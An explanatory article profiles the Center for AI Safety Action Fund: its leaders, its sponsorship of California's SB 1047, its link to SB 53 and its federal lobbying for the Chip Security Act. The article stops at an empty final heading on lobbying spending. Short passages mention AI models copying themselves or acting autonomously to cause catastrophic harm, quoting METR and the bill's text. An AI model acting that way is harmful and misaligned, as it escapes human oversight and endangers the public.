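# The Center for AI Safety Action Fund: Its Leaders and Its Lobbying

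## What is the Action Fund, and who runs it?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a small American advocacy organisation that lobbies Congress and state legislatures on artificial intelligence. It is the political affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research charity, and the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks leads both. On its website, the CAIS Action Fund says it is nonpartisan and aims to keep the United States in the lead on AI and to protect against national security threats from the technology. In its tax returns for 2023 and 2024, it gives a broader mission, to promote policies that "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", which matches CAIS's own mission almost word for word.

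Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. It is best known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI professors signed it, as did the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CAIS's less well-known work includes technical research on AI safety, a textbook, an online course, and a computing cluster that it lets researchers use. In its review of the year, CAIS counted around 350 researchers who had used the cluster (Center for AI Safety, 2024).

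### Why a charity sets up a second organisation

CAIS and the Action Fund are separate organisations because of American tax law. CAIS is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities and universities. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return it must limit lobbying to a small enough share of its work and stay out of election campaigns. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organisation. Its donors get no deduction, but it can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as they don't become its main activity. It reported no campaign activity for 2024.

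Lobbying here means asking legislators, or asking the public to ask them, to vote a particular way on particular legislation. A charity can publish research on AI risk and brief officials on it without coming near the lobbying limit. But it would risk its tax status if it did much work such as helping to write a bill, paying lobbyists to get it through a legislature, or urging voters to call the governor. Charities that want to do more of this usually set up a second corporation, with its own board and accounts, to do the lobbying.

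### A founding in 2023 and a launch in 2024

The Action Fund dates from July 2023, two months after the extinction statement. In its first tax return, which the filings site Intellispect reproduces, it described itself as newly formed and still working on "obtaining 501(c)(4) status". In the notes to its 2024 return, it treated the exemption as settled. Its registration to lobby Congress took effect on 11 September 2023, and it hired Varun Krovi, a Washington lobbyist, the same month. In October, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that CAIS had "recently registered its first federal lobbyist", but the registration is in the Action Fund's name. Journalists often confuse the two.

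The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) itself gives a later date, writing in its 2024 review that it had "launched" the Action Fund that year. The same review describes a July 2024 event in Washington at which CAIS "formally launched" both the Action Fund and itself. CAIS was already two years old by then, so "launched" refers to a public debut. The Action Fund was much smaller before 2024, however. In 2023 it had two employees and spent $139,139, none of it on outside lobbyists. In 2024 it spent about $2.4 million.

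The Action Fund made its debut at a reception on Capitol Hill on 24 July 2024. More than 100 people came, according to Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event* (2024). Representative French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, gave the opening remarks, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, discussed Congress's approach to AI with Pamela Brown of CNN. Brown then moderated a panel with Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who sat on CAIS's board. Except for Hill, every serving member of Congress on the published guest list was a Democrat, as were the three senators whose chiefs of staff came. By then, the Action Fund had spent months co-sponsoring SB 1047, the California bill on the safety of large AI models.

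That bill's author had some part in the founding too. Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, explained the origin in May 2024 on a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*. CAIS created the new body "partially", Calvin said, because policymakers kept getting in touch, including Scott Wiener, the state senator who went on to carry SB 1047. CAIS wanted a vehicle for more direct policy work than a 501(c)(3) can do. (Calvin put it as something such charities cannot do at all, which is a little too strong, since they may lobby within limits.)

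Pirate Wires, an outlet critical of the bill, used this remark to argue that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, and later added an editor's note on the order of events. The editors first report Calvin as saying that the Action Fund came after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor", but then give a sequence in which the Action Fund already existed when he made that request. In both versions, Wiener was in contact with CAIS before the Action Fund existed. It is less clear how much his interest influenced its creation. Calvin said "partially", which leaves room for other reasons. The Action Fund also registered to lobby Congress about five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, which would be an odd first step for a group whose only purpose was a state bill.

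### How separate the two bodies are

Calvin called the Action Fund the 501(c)(4) affiliate of CAIS, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced it to podcast listeners as CAIS's "advocacy affiliate". But on its 2024 return, which the filings site Siviq republishes, the Action Fund answered "no" when asked whether it was related to any other organisation. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile drawn from registry data, also lists it as "independent".

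These descriptions can all be true, because the tax form treats two nonprofits as related if one controls the other or the same people control both. Control usually means holding more than half the board seats, so one shared leader is not enough. The Action Fund's first return lists five directors during 2023: Hendrycks as president, Krovi, Bri Treece as secretary, and two successive treasurers, Kelsey Lawler and Anthony Barrett. A year later the board had only two voting members, one of them independent. They were probably Hendrycks and Krovi, because Krovi's pay is all that appears on the line for officers, directors and key employees, and Hendrycks takes none. If so, Hendrycks held exactly half the votes, just short of control as the form defines it.

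In practice, the two groups are closely tied. The Action Fund listed CAIS's website as its own on its 2024 return. Its accounts for that year also record $98,798 in donated services and use of facilities. CAIS would be an obvious donor, though the return doesn't identify one. CAIS counts advocacy as one of its three kinds of work, alongside research and field-building, and includes the Action Fund's work under advocacy. The money is easier to separate, because gifts to CAIS are tax-deductible and gifts to the Action Fund are not. The appeal for tax-deductible donations at the end of CAIS's 2024 review was therefore for gifts to the charity.

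### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks is the Action Fund's president. Both returns list him in that post, unpaid, at five hours a week, and the 2024 return also names him as principal officer. The team page on the Action Fund's website omits him, and a press release about its advice to the Trump administration, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, identifies him only as "CAIS founder". The Action Fund based those recommendations on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

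His main job is at CAIS, where he is executive director. The Action Fund's presidency is separate from that of CAIS, a charity that appointed Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, as its own president in 2026. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* announced the appointment and a new Frontier Security Institute, which is also a CAIS project.

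Hendrycks came to policy from research and has a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, credits him with two contributions that are used far outside the safety field. One is GELU, a mathematical function that many neural networks, including the GPT models, apply to the signals passing through them. The other is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that became a standard way to compare language models. He has also advised companies, including Scale AI. In 2023 he became safety adviser to xAI for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). The conflict-of-interest charge concerns Gray Swan, an AI safety company he co-founded.

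### Varun Krovi

The president works five hours a week, so Krovi runs the Action Fund day to day. He joined in September 2023, and at the Washington reception ten months later his title was still director of government relations and public policy. He was executive director by November 2025, when he signed the 2024 return. The return lists him under that title for his whole time there, so it doesn't show when he was promoted. He received $293,975 in pay and benefits for 2024.

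The CAIS Action Fund's team page, *Action Fund Team*, describes Krovi as "a Chief of Staff on Capitol Hill" but doesn't name the member he served, Brenda Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat. He managed a staff of 18 and a budget of $1.3 million for her, according to Cozen O'Connor (2023), the law firm whose lobbying practice hired him that March. House pay records on LegiStorm list him as her deputy chief of staff in early 2020, so he was presumably promoted later. He then worked at the lobbying firm Invariant, where he represented companies on technology policy, and at a nonprofit that promotes technology to prevent pandemics. He stayed at Cozen O'Connor for about six months before the Action Fund hired him.

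His biography on the team page also credits him with a "key role" in shaping two pieces of federal policy. The first is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. There is decent evidence that he worked on the law, but as a lobbyist. Cozen O'Connor listed it among the issues on which he had represented clients at Invariant. The team page makes the claim in the same sentence as his Capitol Hill job, which leaves the impression that he helped write the law as a congressional aide.

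The second claim concerns the "NIST Risk Management Framework". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has two frameworks with roughly that name. The older one covers the security of government information systems. The biography almost certainly refers to the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build or use AI. Cozen O'Connor's announcement, published two months later, highlighted Krovi's work on AI but did not mention the framework. A lobbyist with technology clients could easily have contributed to it, but the Action Fund is the only source for the claim that Krovi played a key role.

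### Nathan Calvin, Brian McGrail and the size of the staff

Calvin was the Action Fund's public voice during the fight over SB 1047. He has a law degree and a master's in public policy from Stanford, and before joining he spent a year as a technology policy fellow with the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*, he led the Action Fund's work on the bill with Wiener and with Encode, an advocacy group that Sneha Revanur started while in high school. He then moved to Encode, where he is general counsel and vice president of state affairs. Encode reports on its news page that OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025, and that a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home while he was at dinner with his wife. Both the subpoena and his part in SB 53, California's 2025 AI law, came after he left the Action Fund.

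Brian McGrail joined in February 2025 as policy lead and senior counsel, and his background suited a group that was turning towards national security. Lawfare's *Brian McGrail* lists him as a former senior adviser to Don Graves, the deputy secretary of commerce under President Biden. He worked there on the overlap between critical technologies and national security, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Brian McGrail*, a speaker's profile for a Harvard event on 5 November 2025. Before joining the department, he had clerked for two federal judges and worked as a litigator.

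McGrail has since left the Action Fund and is now senior policy counsel at Encode, an ally that also employs Calvin. The two lawyers did the Action Fund's most visible policy work. The Harvard profile still lists McGrail at the Action Fund, but he was on Encode's staff list with Calvin by July 2026, and Encode's *Brian McGrail* describes his Action Fund job as a past one.

They left behind a very small staff. The Action Fund reported two employees for 2023 and four for 2024. Krovi and Calvin were two of the four, and a third was very likely Thomas Woodside, whom Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence* introduced as a policy analyst there who had worked on SB 1047. Subtracting Calvin's salary from the total wages for ordinary staff leaves about $112,000 for the other two, which suggests that they held junior posts or worked only part of the year. The Action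 Fund paid lobbying firms, lawyers and other contractors about three times what it spent on its own employees. Since at least February 2026, Krovi has been the only person on its team page. The page may leave out junior staff, but with Calvin and McGrail gone, he is the only full-time leader the Action Fund presents to the public.

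## What did it do for California's SB 1047?

The Action Fund was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the most expensive AI models guard against catastrophes. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes it or helps to write it, then campaigns for it. The bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, in this case Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Legislative staff name a bill's sponsors under "source" in their analyses. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects these analyses, lists the Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, whose California arm worked on the bill.

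### The Action Fund and its co-sponsors

The sponsors wanted different things. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the supporters' side of the story after the veto. The group also wanted cloud companies and the largest AI developers to publish their prices and stop favouring some customers over others. Encode Justice, as Encode was then called, brought young activists. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by the blog, said it also recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA late in the campaign. The Action Fund cared most about the catastrophic risks in CAIS's extinction statement.

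It is hard to establish how much of the text the Action Fund wrote. Astral Codex Ten credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics, but its author is only guessing that Hendrycks's side supplied the technical expertise. *SB 1047* (2024), by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, provides firmer evidence. It criticises an exemption for harms that would be about as easy to cause without AI. For example, the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. It then explains what "the author and sponsors" meant by the clause. So in June, four months after Wiener introduced the bill, the staff still treated the sponsors as partly responsible for its wording.

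The sponsors also wrote letters to legislators, which staff quoted at length. One letter from the spring cited the extinction statement and a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had written that it was "no longer obvious" that systems more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause a catastrophe. In an analysis that CalMatters reproduces, Senate staff attributed this letter to "the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor", but their list of supporters has the Action Fund as the sponsor, so the letter was probably the Action Fund's. By August the Action Fund was also arguing that the bill would protect the benefits of AI and help with "leveling the playing field for academics and startups", which was Economic Security California Action's cause.

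The Action Fund was well placed to recruit scientists. Senator Scott Wiener's office put Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, at the top of its list of endorsements, and both had signed CAIS's statement the year before. Elon Musk also endorsed the bill. Astral Codex Ten speculates that Hendrycks, who advises Musk's company xAI, deserves much of the credit for that. In its review of 2024, CAIS counted over 70 academics and 120 employees of leading AI companies among the bill's supporters, but wrote only that the coalition "came together". Hendrycks probably recruited some of them, given his connections.

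The same review claims that 77% of California voters supported the bill, but it doesn't name the pollster or give the question. Poll wording mattered a great deal in this fight. According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents released a poll that described the bill in slanted terms, and supporters then worked out a fair wording with them. The poll using that wording found 62% in favour and 25% against, which is probably a better estimate than 77% and still shows support by a wide margin.

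In September, more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office and over 7,000 signed a petition. CAIS gives these totals for the whole campaign, not for the Action Fund alone. The bill analyses list the bill's supporters but not what they spent. California has its own lobbying reports, separate from the federal ones.

### What developers would have had to do

The bill applied only to "covered models", which were those that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, at a cost of over $100 million at market prices for computing. In June 2024, Assembly staff estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power. A company that retrained someone else's covered model took over responsibility for it if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but only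 the Legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation.

The duties all related to "critical harm". In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), this term covers:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
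- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime for a person;
- other harms of comparable severity.

It leaves out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut down the training, the model and every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would shut the model down. It had to follow this protocol and publish it with trade secrets and sensitive details redacted.

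Before releasing a model, the bill also required the developer to test it, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor every year.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Such incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Developers could not stop employees or contractors from taking safety concerns to the state, or punish them for it, even if the concern was about a smaller model. Cloud companies had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

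The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages. A court could compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors when judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

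### What the amendments took out

Under the original bill, a company had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. If it could, and certified this under penalty of perjury, it was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to this requirement in April, and later called a revised version a "catch-22", because a company can't test a model that it hasn't trained. The Assembly privacy committee agreed in June and removed the exemption. This gave industry little relief, since every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and run the tests. The committee also made outside audits compulsory and replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear ban.

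Wiener made the deepest cuts to the bill in August, on advice from industry. He removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, issued safety guidance and advised the attorney general on violations. He moved some of its work to an existing agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. He also dropped the perjury clause and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had hesitated over an earlier version. According to Astral Codex Ten, it supported the bill after Wiener took its feedback into account.

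Senate staff wrote that the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026. Economic Security California Action lost the most of any sponsor. The final text has no rule on prices, and instead of having the state build the CalCompute cluster, it called only for a plan, which depended on new money in the budget.

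### The objections and the replies

Much of the opposition came from people who worked with open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run or modify. CalChamber argued that these developers could not shut down copies on other people's computers and should not be liable for what strangers did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, attacked the bill's "kill switch" in *Fortune*. Supporters had a good answer to the shutdown objection, because the June amendments limited the requirement to copies that the developer controls. Committee staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

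The complaint about liability was stronger. A developer still had to take reasonable care to stop modified copies of its model from causing critical harm. The committee's staff doubted whether a developer could guarantee the safety of a model that other people had retrained with almost a third of the original computing power. They noted that OpenAI's models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 new examples. The August amendments eased this problem by requiring reasonable care instead of a guarantee, but they did not remove it.

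Dozens of start-ups opposed the bill, as did Y Combinator, which funds many of them. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that it would entrench the largest AI companies. Wiener replied that the vast majority of start-ups would have "zero new duties", since the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Astral Codex Ten adds that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which would be surprising if they had stood to gain from it. Wiener's reply is convincing on direct costs, but many start-ups build their products on larger companies' open models, and would have suffered if the bill had made those companies less willing to publish them.

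Chamber of Progress also dismissed the risks as "speculative fiction". Encode Justice acknowledged in its letter that models above the threshold did "not yet publicly exist", but expected them soon. The two sides disagreed about whether to write rules before or after the first serious harm. Assembly staff sided with the sponsors, quoting a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

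There were also rumours that founders could go to jail. These had some basis, because until August the bill required certification under penalty of perjury, a felony in California. The Senate Appropriations Committee had warned that counties might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to jail more people. But perjury means deliberately lying under oath, so a founder whose honest assessment turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. The final bill dropped the clause and relied on civil penalties alone.

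### Passage and veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30–9 the next day. Senate opposition rose from one vote to nine mainly because six senators who had not voted in May now voted no. Only two senators, Becker and Ochoa Bogh, switched from yes to no.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large one would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected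 the industry's argument that California should leave regulation to the federal government.

Astral Codex Ten called Newsom's first reason absurd, since nobody on either side had been asking for more rules on small models. The sponsors had offered to exempt those models to reassure start-ups. The blog suggests that donors mattered more, and names the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and "apparently lobbied against the bill". This is weak evidence of a motive, and it comes from the losing side. Newsom's second reason deserves more credit. Many people think that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models, although such rules would do little to stop a terrorist group from misusing a model.

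In its review of the year, CAIS mentioned the veto only briefly. It wrote more about the coalition and said it looked forward to working with the incoming administration in Washington.

### SB 53, the law that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend rules for advanced AI, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and drew on the group's work. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 keeps the older bill's computing threshold and most of its transparency rules, but drops nearly everything that would have let the state stop a company from training or releasing a model.

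| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | Models over 10^26 calculations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No |
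| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| CalCompute | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded |

Some of the narrowing came very late, in final changes that the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in September 2025. These changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept companies' risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Encode told a reporter that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The office's involvement probably made a second veto less likely.

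The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and a newer group, Secure AI Project. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed the same three in July. Calvin worked on SB 53, but as an employee of Encode. The Action Fund's clearest link to the law is therefore indirect, through the ideas SB 53 took from SB 1047, which the Action Fund had sponsored the year before.

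## What has it asked Washington for, and what has it spent?

While the Action Fund was campaigning for SB 1047 in Sacramento, it was also asking Congress to fund the government's own AI experts, a less contentious request. Most of them worked at NIST, the standards agency, which was setting up a US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Since 2025 the Action Fund has concentrated on keeping American AI chips out of China.

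### The $10 million for the AI Safety Institute

In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety credits the Action Fund with organising two letters. The Action Fund co-led the first, in which more than 80 technology organisations asked Congress to fully fund NIST's work on AI. It "successfully advocated" for $10 million for the institute through the second, a "bipartisan congressional letter".

By 7 January 2024, four senators had written to the appropriators, the members of Congress who write spending bills, to ask for $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, according to Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). The senators were Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the Senate's work on AI. Congress then allowed up to $10 million for the institute in its March spending package.

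It is harder to tell how much the Action Fund contributed. CAIS doesn't name the signatories of the letter it organised, so it's unclear whether this is the same letter. Akin, a law firm that lobbied for the Action Fund that year, doesn't mention an outside organiser. As majority leader, Schumer also had far more power over the budget than the Action Fund, which was six months old and had two employees. The Action Fund may well have helped draft the letter or find signatories, but the money could easily have come without the group's help. Elsewhere in the review, CAIS makes the safer claim that it "helped secure" funding.

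In 2024, the Action Fund also sent congressional offices 15 proposals for adding AI safety measures to defence and general spending bills, according to Longterm Wiki, an online database. The entry doesn't list the proposals or record whether Congress adopted any.

### The turn to national security

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. The Action Fund replied in March with recommendations based on *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. The recommendations kept the paper's three headings: nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness.

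Nonproliferation means keeping the most powerful AI chips away from terrorists and hostile states, much as governments try to control nuclear weapons materials. CAIS Action Fund asked for stronger export controls, a licensing and notification system for controlled chips, and mandatory location verification, a technical check that an exported chip is where it should be. It also suggested that the AI Safety Institute, whose funding it had sought a year earlier, might focus on enforcing export controls, which would have been a very different job for the institute.

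The section on deterrence is based on the paper's most controversial idea. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a country close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project, and that the threat of sabotage could discourage everyone from racing. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Action Fund accordingly asked for more spying on foreign AI projects and stronger offensive cyber capabilities. In the same section, it also asked for stronger reporting requirements for American developers of frontier models, the request closest to SB 1047.

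Competitiveness covered more chip factories in the United States, easier immigration for AI experts, and secure supplies of drones and robots. The Action Fund returned to the theme in April in *Joining the ASAP Coalition* (2025). Rounds and Heinrich lead ASAP, the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030. Joining committed the Action Fund to little beyond general support for investment in AI and computing, but it tied the group to two of the senators who had requested funding for the institute.

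The CAIS Action Fund's longer list, *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, includes a registry of cutting-edge chips, protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement that providers of advanced models know who their customers are. It also proposes a public-private foundation to help the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. But the Action Fund has campaigned publicly for only one federal bill, the Chip Security Act.

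### How the Chip Security Act would work

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead, according to FDD Action (2026), a national security group that also supports the bill. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version. The bill would require companies to check that advanced chips sold abroad have not gone on to China or another forbidden destination.

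The Action Fund's preferred method is "ping-based location verification". A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the actual limit is tighter.

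Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't make it look closer without stealing its key. A chip that answers a server in Malaysia within a few milliseconds therefore can't be in China. In *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a reply to the bill's opponents, the CAIS Action Fund claims that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

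The bill doesn't require this method, however. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also counts periodic visits to data centres as a "chip security mechanism". Another option is a certificate from an American company that keeps control of the chips. These alternatives are useful for "air-gapped" data centres, which could not answer a ping because they have no connection to outside networks. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanism to require. It would have up to a year to impose the rule, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable".

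Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly points out that the text calls the visits "periodic" but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler with enough warning could move chips in or out before the auditors arrive. The ping is harder to fool, but even it would only detect smuggling, and someone would still have to act on the warning. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* (2025) says the Bureau of Industry and Security currently lacks the resources to stop smuggling.

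### Where the figure of 140,000 chips comes from

The Action Fund's main evidence for the bill is an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. It cited this estimate in its September 2025 explainer, its December 2025 reply to critics, and its March 2026 endorsement.

The number matches the middle estimate in a 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. They put the total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. The range is wide because researchers have to work from court cases, press reports and advertisements by Chinese resellers. The Action Fund calls its figure an estimate but leaves out the range, which makes the figure look much more certain than it is.

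Other counts measure different things. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that over a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Large-scale smuggling is not in serious doubt, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, has called it "just a fact". According to the Action Fund, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence" of diversion. Even 10,000 chips, the low end of the range, would be enough to build a substantial AI cluster.

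### Nvidia's objections and the Action Fund's reply

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, summed up its case as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* similarly objects that a location feature could give attackers a way into the computers that depend on the chips.

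The Action Fund replies that a ping reveals only roughly where a chip is, and can't turn the chip off or show what it is computing. Nvidia's chips can already prove to a remote computer that nobody has tampered with them, and the ping would use the same secure channels. Companies would hold the location data and report to the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This arrangement differs from the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that the government designed so that police could read private messages.

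This is a good answer to the charge of spying, but the Action Fund overstates what the bill does about kill switches. It claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The government couldn't use the Act to demand such a mechanism, but the Act doesn't ban companies from installing one. The Action Fund also promises no new *hardware* vulnerabilities, which doesn't rule out bugs in the new software.

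When Nvidia said it wanted no kill switches, the Action Fund answered, "Neither do we." This conflicts with its own policy priorities, which include building geofencing into chips so that they become "unusable if they end up in unauthorized countries", a kill switch triggered by location. The bill is milder than that proposal, but Nvidia has some reason to worry that supporters of location checks would later ask for more.

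The industry's other argument is that the technology isn't ready. John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in the association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). Trade groups wanted proof that location checks worked at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund called this a catch-22, since nobody can prove the checks work at that scale before deploying them. It also pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that location-checking software was "technically feasible to develop".

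Foster has since strengthened the Action Fund's case. He says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster sponsors the bill, but his account fits Nvidia's earlier public statement. The remaining technical doubt is how well the checks would work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might try to defeat them.

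Trade groups also argue that tracking would drive foreign customers away. The Action Fund argues that reliable tracking would let officials approve more sales, because officials who can't tell where chips go must either refuse sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that some chips will end up in China. The argument is plausible only if the government relaxes its controls in return, and the Action Fund doesn't identify anything in the bill that would make it do so.

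### From endorsement to the defence bill

The Action Fund formally endorsed the bill on 2 March 2026, in *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act*. The bill had been introduced almost ten months earlier, and the group had argued for it publicly since September. It was one of many supporters. Heritage Action, the lobbying arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation, backed the bill in *Stop Giving China Our AI Chips*. The chipmakers announced their opposition the day after the Action Fund's endorsement, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill later that month.

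By July, its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, along with two other export-control measures. Congress passes an NDAA every year, so it often carries bills that might never get a vote of their own. Beijing denounced the effort as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Opponents want to keep the chip measures out. Tiahrt (2026) argued in November, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, that they would harm the American chip industry.

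On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. His committee oversees export controls, so his opposition could have kept the measures out of the defence bill. As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was not law, and negotiators had not settled the defence bill's final text.

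### What the Action Fund has spent on federal lobbying

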